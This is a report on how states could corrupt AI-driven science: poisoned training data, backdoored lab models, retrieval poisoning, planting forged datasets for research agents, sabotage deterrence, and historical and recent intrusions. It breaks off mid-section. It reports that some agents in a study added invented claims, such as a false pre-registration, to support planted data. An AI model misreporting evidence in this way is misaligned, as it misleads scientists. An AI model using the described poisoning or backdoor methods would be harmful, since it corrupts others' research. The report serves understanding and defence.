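# Nation-state threats to AI-driven research: poisoned datasets, manipulated outputs and compromised experiments

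## How AI-driven research works and where it can be corrupted

AI-driven research is scientific work in which artificial-intelligence systems carry out steps that scientists once did themselves, such as finding data, writing analysis code, running simulations and choosing the next experiment. It depends on databases, software and instruments that many people maintain, most of them strangers to one another. A hostile government could exploit that dependence by secretly changing a dataset, program or measurement to lead another country's scientists to wrong results. A state actor is a government body, or a group working for one, that carries out such an operation against another country.

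### What AI systems now do in research

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four overlapping classes of system. An AI assistant helps with particular tasks under close human direction. An agentic system plans and runs a multi-step computational study. A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software uses each result to choose the next experiment. An "AI Scientist" also forms hypotheses and revises them based on its results. The broader term "research agent" covers any AI system that carries out several steps of a study by itself, such as finding data, writing the analysis code and drafting conclusions.

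Such systems were doing a good deal of research by the autumn of 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents surveyed 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The claim soon became controversial, as Hunt reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), so it is safer evidence of the scale of the agents' search than of the importance of what they found.

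A week after Anthropic's announcement, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden presented a laboratory that studies brewer's yeast in a closed loop. Its builders supplied information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then identified biological questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the outcomes, as Wik describes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). King, the yeast study's senior author, expects people to keep setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics, while machines take on more of the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. False data would enter during those routine cycles.

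The third example is a search for catalysts that help produce hydrogen. A team from Taiwan and the United States built a platform that mixes chemicals, deposits a catalyst, measures it, cleans the electrode and picks the next recipe. The platform tested about 1,200 recipes in roughly 3,000 hours, according to Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery* (2026). The team estimates that the same work by hand would take at least 600 days.

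### One study, from public data to published conclusion

Suppose a university group wants a cheaper catalyst of this kind. The group is fictional, but governments do care about catalysts. In October 2026 Caltech announced, in *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026), that the US Department of Energy was funding AI-driven work on them.

The group begins with public data, which are measurements that other laboratories have posted in open repositories. It trusts that the numbers match what the instruments recorded and that the description fits the file. The original contributor, a repository administrator or anyone who stole a password from one of them could change either. A stranger with no access to the original could still post an altered copy beside it. The group needs the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from, who handled it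 and what they changed. For many open datasets, that record may be only a text file written by whoever uploaded them.

The group then uses a trained model to predict from a recipe how well the catalyst will perform. It may train the model on the public data or download one that somebody else has trained. Either way, the model depends on the training records, the file that stores its parameters and the training code, which usually uses libraries written by outside programmers. Data contributors, the model's supplier and the library maintainers could each alter at least one of these.

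The group then gives its question to a research agent, which searches the repositories, selects datasets and writes the code to analyse them. Unless told to check further, the agent may choose datasets by their search ranking, description and popularity. Outsiders can manipulate all three. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) notes that three of the four data platforms it examined count owners' downloads of their own datasets. The vendor could change the agent's behaviour more directly.

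Before any lab work, the catalyst group runs simulations to narrow the list of candidates. AI systems are taking over this computation stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude reworked more than 30 open-source biology models in under four weeks to make them faster. The company released the new versions in September 2026. The release shows how quickly a single source can come to supply software to a whole field, though nothing suggests that anything is wrong with that code. The catalyst group trusts its simulation program, the libraries it depends on and the shared computer on which they run, so a maintainer, a system administrator or an intruder with an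 administrator's rights could change its results. The direct check is independent recomputation, which means repeating the calculation on a system that shares no software, network or administrators with the first.

The most promising recipes go to an automated experiment. On the real platform, a Python program coordinates the pumps, valves, gas supply and potentiostat (which controls the voltage and measures the current), and people can operate it remotely. The group trusts the labels on its bottles, the calibration of its instruments and the readings that come back. Laboratory staff, a supplier with maintenance access or an intruder on the network could interfere with any of these.

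The software uses each reading at this stage to decide what to try next, so a false reading can misdirect later experiments as well as spoil its own record. Each search campaign on the real platform ran 60 experiments to find a promising region and then 60 more around the candidate it had found. An error in the first half could send the whole second half to the wrong place. The team measured four of the resulting recipes again by hand, which is a good way to expose a catalyst that only seems to work. Remeasuring cannot help with a good catalyst that the search passed over, because no one has a reason to pick it out of the hundreds of rejected recipes.

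Finally, the agent drafts a paper and the group publishes it with the data. Reviewers assume that the text matches what happened in the laboratory. Anyone with edit access to the deposited files could alter them after review. The conclusion also becomes public data for the next group, whose agent may find it within days.

### Integrity attacks and four ways to carry them out

King says science suits AI partly because "nature is honest": observations may be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the observer. That seems right, but this honesty does not extend to the repositories, libraries and control software between nature and the scientist, because people run those. An integrity attack changes data, software or results without the owner knowing.

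Theft and disruption differ from the corruption of results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI, makes a similar distinction for AI models. It separates integrity violations, in which the attacker forces a model to misperform in a chosen direction, from privacy compromises, which leak information, and availability breakdowns, which deny people timely use of a system. If a spy copies the catalyst group's best recipe, the group still has a good recipe. If an intruder locks the computing cluster, the group loses weeks of work but knows about it on the first morning. If an intruder alters the readings for one family of recipes, the laboratory still works, but the group believes something false about those recipes. The same break-in may allow more than one of these attacks, since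 someone who can read a file can often write to it.

Four methods come up repeatedly in the literature. Training-data poisoning means altering or adding records in the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) gives the example of a materials model that recommends unsafe alloys because someone fed it flawed data on their properties. Poisoned data changes the model's parameters, so correcting the database afterwards does not repair a model already trained on it.

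In indirect data poisoning, the attacker publishes a falsified dataset where a research agent may find and use it, and needs no access to the agent or its training. In the catalyst study, this could be a copy of a well-known database with some values changed and a confident description attached. The agent downloads the copy, analyses it competently and still reaches a wrong conclusion. Gyevnár and colleagues, who introduced the term and tried the method on three commercial agents, assume throughout that the scientist is honest and the model has not been tampered with. The method is troubling because it can corrupt a study even when nobody inside it has done anything wrong.

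A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model has learned and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The output that the attacker wants is the payload. Chaturvedi and colleagues imagine a model for laboratory automation that sabotages experiments whenever one chemical identifier comes up. It would work normally with every other compound, so it would probably pass an ordinary accuracy test. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. In a laboratory, the attacker may have less need to control the inputs, because a chemist who studies the compound will enter its identifier anyway.

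The remaining method exploits retrieval. Many AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of records, called the retrieval corpus, as well as drawing on what the model learned in training. If someone slips in a false abstract reporting that nickel catalysts dissolve within hours, the group's assistant may repeat the claim and cite the abstract. Unlike with poisoned training data, deleting the abstract stops it from feeding later answers. Gyevnár and colleagues also point out that to attack retrieval, an attacker must normally know which collection the system will search, whereas a dataset for indirect poisoning can sit anywhere on the open web.

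### Aim, access, knowledge and secrecy

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Gyevnár and colleagues use much the same categories. Research sabotage requires adding secrecy to these, which gives a model with four parts: the attacker's aim, access, knowledge and need for secrecy.

Attackers range from white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data and design, to black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about it and can only use it or publish material for it, as any outsider can. Their access varies as widely, from an account on a public repository to a job in the laboratory.

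Criminals mostly want money. Extortionists have to reveal an attack to get paid, so they need secrecy only until they send the ransom note. An undetected error in someone's catalyst data earns a criminal nothing unless a customer will pay for it.

Companies are a harder case, because some have corrupted science deliberately and over long periods. Gyevnár and colleagues cite a 1969 memo in which the tobacco firm Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In the corporate frauds they describe, the firm designed or funded the research, its employees or hired writers drafted the papers, academics lent their names, and good journals published the results. Such a firm hides its role but needs the conclusion to be as public as possible. A state might want the same thing, but it might also want a rival's programme to fail without anything being published. It would then have to conceal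 the tampering as well as its own role, possibly for years.

States also differ from other attackers in the access they can arrange. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, pressure a supplier in its own country or maintain an intrusion that will never recoup its cost, and it can hire people who know the science. A careless scientist has the best access and knowledge of anyone, but doesn't intend harm and has no reason to hide mistakes except to avoid embarrassment.

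These profiles help defenders decide what to guard against, but they do not identify the attacker. The attacker in Gyevnár and colleagues' study needs only an account on an open platform, the published literature and a modern AI system, so a state, a firm or a student could carry out indirect data poisoning. Governments also hire criminals and own companies. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation, requires a different kind of evidence.

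### Why honest error and deliberate corruption can look alike

Suppose the catalyst group publishes a paper that wrongly ranks an iron-cobalt recipe above a nickel one. An electrode may have drifted, the agent may have merged two datasets that used different units, or someone may have changed the readings. The paper would contain the same table and confident wording in each case.

Honest mistakes of this sort are common. Writing about agents in biology, Anthropic warns against unintentionally mixing records from two genetic databases, treating partial genomes as complete and missing relevant records because their descriptions are inconsistent. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports four faults found in controlled experiments, with no attacker involved, on two open-source systems that automate research from hypothesis to paper: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test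 data leak into training, misusing measures of success and selecting favourable results after the fact. Gyevnár and colleagues, discussing that work, note that these faults are much harder to detect from the finished paper than from the logs of the run. This may be partly because existing systems link hypotheses, experiments, evidence and claims only weakly, as Yao, Xu and colleagues argue in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

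Suppose, for illustration, that one study in ten contains an honest error of a certain kind, and that a state has planted the same kind of error in one study in a thousand. Among 10,000 studies, there would be about 1,000 honest errors and 10 planted ones. An investigator who finds such an error and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of tampering at about 1 per cent. The chance would be higher for a laboratory that a foreign government had good reason to target. Still, an attacker who imitates a common mistake makes the tampering easy to explain as an honest error.

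The evidence that could tell the cases apart is mostly outside the paper, in run logs, file histories and login records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require authors to submit the logs and code of the whole automated process. This requirement would expose many honest errors, but it would help against a state only if the intruder who changed the readings could not also change the logs.

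## Why a state would corrupt another country's research, and what states have done so far

A false reading in the catalyst study gives more reason to suspect tampering if a government stood to gain from it. A government might want to slow a rival's research programme, send it down a false path, discredit its science or steer its policy. In each case it could steal the research instead, which is often safer.

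### When corruption serves a state better than theft

Unlike sabotage, theft gives the attacker something it may be able to use. Suppose country A is two years behind country B in catalysts and level with country C. If A steals B's recipes and can use them, it catches up with B and moves two years ahead of C. If A instead delays B by two years, it catches up with B but gains nothing on C, which also catches up with B without taking any of the risk. A should therefore prefer sabotage only where it cannot use what it steals, or where B's success would endanger A even if A had the same thing. Russia may be in such a position in AI. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, since it cannot otherwise compete.

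Slowing a programme by spoiling its results is harder than it sounds, at least in an automated laboratory. The hydrogen-catalyst platform usually takes about 300 hours to run a search campaign of 120 experiments, so an intruder who ruined one campaign would delay the team by less than two weeks. Ruining ten in a row would cause a delay of about four months. But if the team had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each time (an invented figure), the intruder would have only a 35 per cent chance of escaping notice all ten times. A state that merely wants delay could lock the laboratory's computers instead, and theft would close the gap by advancing the state's own research.

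A state could gain more from each act of tampering by sending a rival down a false path. If altered readings make the best family of recipes look worthless, the group drops it and may not come back for years. But the state has to know which family is best, so it would probably steal the research before corrupting it. Scientists in rival countries read the same journals and download the same databases, so a published false result would also mislead the attacker's own chemists unless somebody warned them, and each warning would increase the number of people who know about the tampering. Another laboratory may also repeat the work and get the right answer. Both problems are smaller when the rival works in secret, which makes a weapons programme a better target than university chemistry. Corrupting research carries a greater risk of escalation than stealing it, because a false value in a drug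 study or a reactor design could kill people.

A state that wants to discredit another country's science needs the errors to become public and has to hide only its own role. It might plant mistakes in a prominent study and arrange for someone to find them, or steal a regulator's internal messages, alter a few and leak them among the genuine ones. If this works, patients and foreign partners stop believing that country's results, including the sound ones. Leaking only genuine documents may be enough, because an embarrassing document does damage without giving the victim a forgery to expose. The main risk for the state is being identified, since proof of its involvement would turn a scandal about bad science into one about sabotage.

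In the remaining case, the state cares less about the science than about a decision that rests on it. Governments use studies to approve drugs, set pollution limits and choose which exports to restrict. Theft can reveal what another government is about to decide, which is often all a negotiator needs, but it cannot change the decision. A falsified study might change it, although its influence would usually be small. If officials average ten studies of equal weight and a state inflates the estimate in one by half, the average rises by only about 5 per cent. The attack makes more sense where a decision depends on little evidence. Arms control may be such a field, and Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes confidence in evidence there as a strategic asset in itself. The article acknowledges that there is no public case of AI-generated citations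 undermining a nuclear assessment.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

Military analysts have begun to discuss corrupting data as a strategy in its own right. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes this strategy possible, and that the strategy could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. Its starting point is that armed forces already rely on such AI. The US military uses a system called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI to guide everything from logistics to cyber operations.

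*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes covert poisoning as a way the United States could make an adversary's AI less reliable. It warns that adversaries will try the same. In one of its examples, a system that sorts surveillance images misreads the terrain because its training data contained contaminated records of it.

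Poisoning data may be more useful for slowing another country's research than for fighting a war. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* contrasts it with ordinary sabotage, such as contaminating the petrol for an armoured vehicle, where the harm follows soon after. Corrupted records may do nothing for years, which is a serious drawback for a commander who needs an enemy system to fail on a particular night but matters much less to a government that wants to hold back a ten-year research programme. The delay also makes the legal position less clear. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, that position already depends heavily on what the state intends the corruption to achieve.

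### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most developed argument that states will sabotage one another's research is about AI research itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will deter each other by threatening to disable AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

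The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might be able to overpower every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Foreign governments would then fear that the leading country would use its advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". They would find it hard to believe any promise it made beforehand. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the sabotage escalating from covert interference, which includes data poisoning, to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres.

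Critics answered within weeks. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a country loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue and hope that the rival doesn't attack.

Simple algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let V be the value of success, q the probability that sabotage succeeds, and c the harm successful sabotage does to the victim beyond the loss of the programme. A country that stops gets nothing. A country that races can expect (1 − q)V − qc, which is positive when q is below V/(V + c). If c is zero, racing is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If c is a quarter of V, racing is better as long as q is below 80 per cent.

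Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to divert spending from research to protection. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if rivals tied their threats to them, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would keep racing regardless if it expected such a firm response. In terms of the algebra, they are raising c and lowering V, which is reasonable, but much of their reply defends slowing a race, which achieves less than preventing one.

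In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) challenge earlier steps in the argument. They question whether one country could get so far ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart, and whether governments would have the foresight to act in time. They also point out that nuclear deterrence depends on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked, and that MAIM provides neither. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one, and that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They say MAIM does not need retaliation, because the saboteur acts to stop a project rather than to punish an attack, and that the possibility of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone could prove who did it.

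Another dispute is about timing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond once they saw it begin. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the timeline at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits. Rehman and colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that announcing threats of sabotage would reduce the danger.

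MAIM works only if AI projects remain possible to sabotage, which conflicts with efforts to protect research. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney accordingly lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

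This debate has also not resolved how data poisoning could serve as a deterrent, since it works best on people who suspect nothing and a threat deters only people who know about it. Delaney comes close to a solution when he observes that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The claim alone could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive uses, and it would be easy to make and very hard to disprove.

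Delaney also estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But by his own definitions, that delay occurs at the second step, so its probability should be about 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The larger figure is therefore the better estimate of how likely serious sabotage is, though all three inputs are personal judgements.

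Other proposals try to make the threats unnecessary. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient without trying either to win the race or to restrict it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends an approach closer to traditional deterrence, in which the United States commits to responses such as economic sanctions if a state steals or sabotages its AI. It calls the lack of such a posture a significant gap.

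The case for MAIM doesn't extend easily to the rest of science, because it depends on a government fearing for its survival, and a rival's discovery of a better catalyst doesn't cause that fear. Outside AI and weapons research, a state usually has more to gain from stealing a rival's research than from corrupting it.

### The CIA's flawed technology for the Soviet Union

The United States once corrupted technology that was on its way to the Soviet Union. Weiss, an official who helped to plan the operation, recounts in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that the KGB set up a unit in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. The unit's operating arm, Line X, obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of the items on its list. In 1981 France told President Reagan about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who had handed over 4,000 documents on the programme. The CIA then knew which Western technology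 the Soviet Union still wanted.

In January 1982 Weiss, then on the National Security Council staff, proposed to CIA director William Casey that the agency supply some of the technology the Soviets were seeking, modified to look genuine on arrival and fail later. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, a gas pipeline received flawed turbines, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

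In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Line X was using a dummy company to buy an embargoed computer, so they intercepted the shipping container and filled it with sandbags. Whoever opened the container knew immediately that the purchase had failed. An engineer who later installed one of the altered chips had no such warning and might have spent months looking for the fault in the design.

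Weiss thought that the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet officials would then begin to doubt everything they had stolen. Delaney expects much the same effect from a claim to have tampered with an AI model. The plan also shows that a state relying on stolen research gives its victim a way to mislead it, a drawback of theft that the comparison between countries A and B left out. The Soviet Union was particularly exposed because, in Weiss's judgement, its military and civil sectors largely based their research on the West's.

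How much damage the operation did is much less certain. The best-known claim is that it blew up a pipeline. In a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004), William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, attributed "a huge explosion in Siberia" to CIA computer sabotage. Weiss's own article mentions turbines on a pipeline but no explosion. The journalist Alex French later investigated the story, which "gets murky on close examination", according to a summary reprinted in *the secret history of cold war* (2020).

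Even for the lesser effects, the evidence comes mainly from Weiss, who was assessing his own idea. He writes that the programme had great success and that the Soviets never detected it, but he gives no figures for lost production. He also reports that Soviet authorities arrested Vetrov after a stabbing at about the time of the meeting with Casey, and executed him in 1983. The best source on Line X was therefore gone just as the doctored goods began to arrive. A saboteur who stays hidden can't easily learn from the victim how much damage the sabotage did, and this would be as true of a poisoned dataset as of a turbine.

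### UNC6508 and the research-data servers

The closest modern case to the catalyst group's situation is a campaign against medical research in the United States and Canada. Its targets included leading hospitals, universities, military health institutions and health regulators. Google published the main account, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026), in June 2026. The report attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group that Google tracks as UNC6508 and links to China.

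The intruders consistently targeted servers running REDCap, a program researchers use to build databases and surveys. According to UT Austin RSOC's *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026), nearly every clinical trial and public health study in the United States uses it. The intruders broke into the server at one medical research institution in September 2023, but Google could not establish how. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running alongside the current one, and Google saw the group probing for old versions at several organisations.

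Three months later the group installed malware written for REDCap. It copied itself into each new version when administrators upgraded, so upgrading did not remove it. It also recorded the usernames and passwords that researchers typed and hid them in the database's tables. More than a year after the break-in, the group found that some of these credentials also opened an administrator's account for the wider organisation. It used the account to create an email rule named "Patroit" (sic), which silently forwarded messages containing chosen words to a Gmail address. Activity continued until November 2025. UT Austin RSOC puts the intrusion at more than 14 months, but its start and end dates are about 26 months apart.

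The words in the email rule show that the group wanted information on military strategy, geopolitical policy, advanced technology and medical research. Google lists AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and the US command in the Indo-Pacific among the group's interests. The one disease that stood out was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that had caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025.

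Google judged the motive to be espionage, and the evidence is consistent with that. A government facing an outbreak wants correct research on the disease and would harm itself by corrupting it. The use of an email-forwarding rule also suggests espionage, because such a rule lets an attacker read messages. Whitsell and colleagues report no altered research records, but their investigation followed stolen passwords and forwarded messages, so it might have missed a few changed numbers in a clinical database.

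The access would have allowed such changes. The malware let its operators run any query against the database, including queries that change or delete records, within the permissions of the account running them. REDCap's own account needs write permission to save data. The intruders could also place files on the server, which would let them modify the program to export different numbers from those it stored. With stolen passwords, they could have logged in as researchers and edited records, and any log of changes would show the researcher's name.

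An intruder might need to change very few records to alter a trial's result. Imagine a trial in which 33 of 100 patients recover on a new drug and 20 of 100 recover on a placebo. If the drug does nothing, a standard two-sided test puts the probability of a difference at least this large at about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If an intruder changes two of the 33 recoveries to failures, the probability rises to about 0.07 and the trial misses the threshold. The developer may then abandon a useful drug, and an AI model trained on the exported data will learn the weaker result.

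Control of a REDCap server does not, however, give an intruder access to hospital records, laboratory samples or signed paper forms held elsewhere, or to copies of the data that researchers exported earlier. Staff who compared the altered entries with those originals would find the two missing recoveries. In a properly blinded trial, an intruder might also be unable to tell which patients were taking the drug, and changes made at random would tend to blur a result without pushing it in a chosen direction. The administrator's account could have removed some of these obstacles by giving access to shared drives and other internal systems, but its reach would depend on how each institution had arranged its network.

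Spying and sabotage therefore differ mostly in intention, which can change. The chief security officer of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers can later reuse the same access for disruption or extortion. They could also use it to falsify data.

### Phishing of AI policy experts

Governments also spy on the people who advise on AI policy. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security company Proofpoint that a Chinese group emailed AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms in July 2026. The senders posed first as Lynne Edwards Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the foreign-policy expert Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited recipients to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report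 on export controls, neither of which existed. The first messages were harmless and built trust. Anyone who answered received a link to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service.

With a stolen OneDrive password, a government could read what American advisers thought about export controls before they published it. It could also edit a draft or the spreadsheet behind it, if the victim's account had permission. Proofpoint describes attempts to steal credentials, and the group most likely wanted information. For most purposes, information would be more useful than the ability to alter files, since experts would probably notice a changed argument in their own report, though they might miss a changed figure in an appendix.

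### Evidence of states poisoning data

The public record of state hacking contains far more spying than sabotage. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found few aggressive attacks that sought a dramatic, decisive effect. The data end long before research agents existed. They also cover only discovered operations, so they are better evidence about open disruption than about quiet falsification, which leaves the victim with nothing to report. At least one piece of malware, fast16, was built to falsify scientific calculations.

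Claims about poisoned AI training data mostly concern text. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) asserts that adversaries are poisoning the models defence analysts rely on, but concedes that it is unclear whether the US Department of Defense has encountered the problem in its own systems. The article cites research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the UK AI Security Institute that found adversarial material in the training data of widely used models. This is a reason for concern about what chatbots tell analysts, but it is not an example of a state falsifying measurements in a scientific database.

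## False datasets planted where research agents will find them

A state could use indirect data poisoning to put false measurements in front of another country's scientists without breaking into a database. No state is publicly known to have done this. The best evidence that it could work is *Distributed Denial of Science*, a July 2026 paper by Gyevnár and colleagues that tested the method in 450 runs.

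### An attacker without access

The scientist in the experiment is honest, the model has not been tampered with, and the attacker cannot see the question, the agent or the scientist's computer. An ordinary AI system can help with the forgery, so the attacker needs less expertise in the subject. So that the attacker would not know the questions, one author falsified the datasets while another separately wrote the prompts from descriptions of the topics. The files contained no hidden instructions to the agent, and the authors planted no false papers to support the data.

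They altered the data in four ways. They changed existing values in some datasets so that two quantities falsely appeared to rise and fall together, and they added invented records to some. For one topic, they made up a companion to the genuine dataset. They also wrote misleading descriptions, either in the text file that accompanies a dataset or in the code that loads it. Every falsified dataset had a misleading description and at least one other alteration, and the data on self-driving cars had all four.

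Two of the genuine datasets ended in 2018 and 2021, but their falsified copies included later years. When a copy extends past its original, it is worth asking who collected the extra records, even though most scientists would prefer the more recent version and would normally be right to.

### The 450 runs

The experiment covered five topics: immigration and birth rates in Europe, discrimination in hiring, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars compared with human drivers, and whether using generative AI weakens people's motivation for later tasks. For each topic the authors made two false versions of the data, one that contradicted the finding the genuine data supported and one that exaggerated it. Only one version was online at a time.

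Three commercial agents did the research: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received three kinds of prompt. The shortest was a single neutral sentence asking for research on the topic. A longer one suggested methods and variables. The longest asked for a critical study that compared theories and looked for sources of bias. No prompt mentioned a dataset. Repeating each combination five times gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

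To avoid releasing false data publicly, the authors kept the files in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, four sites where researchers share data and code. They gave the agents a search tool for all four sites and altered its responses to make the private files look public. The logs showed no sign that any agent had noticed.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each run's report, logs and code, and recorded whether the agent had found, downloaded and used the false dataset, and whether it had raised any doubts. As a check, one author scored a random 45 runs by hand. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.80. That is good enough for common outcomes but less reassuring for rare ones. A sample of 45 would contain only about three runs in which an agent had flagged a problem, and the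 model could misread one or two of those without much effect on overall agreement.

### From download to conclusion

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 379 of the 450 runs (84.22 per cent). In 223 runs (49.56 per cent), the final report included false results without a caveat, which the authors call full success. In another 44 runs, the report included them with a caveat or some doubt about the data. Agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6.0 per cent), attributing it to an error of method or reporting in 23 of those and to deliberate manipulation in the other four.

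A run counts as a "full success" if the falsehood reached either the statistics or the conclusion, so some of the 223 runs may contain a false figure that the conclusion did not rest on. Agents drew a false conclusion in 92 of 150 runs with the shortest prompt and 40 of 150 with the critical one. The paper does not give this number for the middle prompt. If it fell between the other two, agents drew a false conclusion in 172 to 224 runs overall, or 38 to 50 per cent, which is still a lot for an attack that consists of one upload.

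False results got through about as often when they contradicted the genuine finding (136 of 225 runs) as when they exaggerated it (131 of 225). The experiment is too small to rule out a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, but it gives no support to the idea that a model's knowledge of the literature makes it more likely to resist a contradiction than an exaggeration.

The 84 per cent figure is the one least likely to hold outside the experiment. The researchers told the agents to use the special search tool before searching the wider internet. They doubt that this mattered much, because the tool returned many datasets and the agents had to choose among them. In a few runs with the shortest prompts, they left the instruction out and the agents still looked for data. Those runs show that agents look for datasets without being told to, but not that they would find this particular one on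 the open web.

The rate of success after a download, 223 out of 379 (59 per cent), is probably more stable. If only one agent in a hundred downloaded the false dataset in real use, about six studies in a thousand would repeat its results without a caveat. Whether that justifies a state's effort depends on how many agents are working on the question.

Some agents made the false dataset seem more credible by adding unsupported claims. One wrote that it came from a pre-registered study (one whose plan was filed in advance), although nothing in the files indicated this. Another reported that a peer-reviewed paper citing the genuine dataset also cited the false one. Agents often explained surprising results by mixing real literature with the forger's own description, which makes the source of the error very hard to trace afterwards.

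Finding the genuine data did not always help. In some runs the agent downloaded both versions, then criticised the genuine one because the false one's description alleged flaws in the genuine data's methods. Agents generally seem to give descriptions a lot of weight. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how two small OpenAI models chose between software tools from their listings, and found that the models gave verifiable claims no more weight than plain praise. Larger models may do better, and choosing a tool is simpler than choosing evidence, but a confident description is the easiest part of a forgery to produce.

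### Why critical questions helped

Gemini reported false results without a caveat in 93 of its 150 runs, Claude in 83 and Codex in 47. Codex flagged 17 problems, Claude 7 and Gemini 3.

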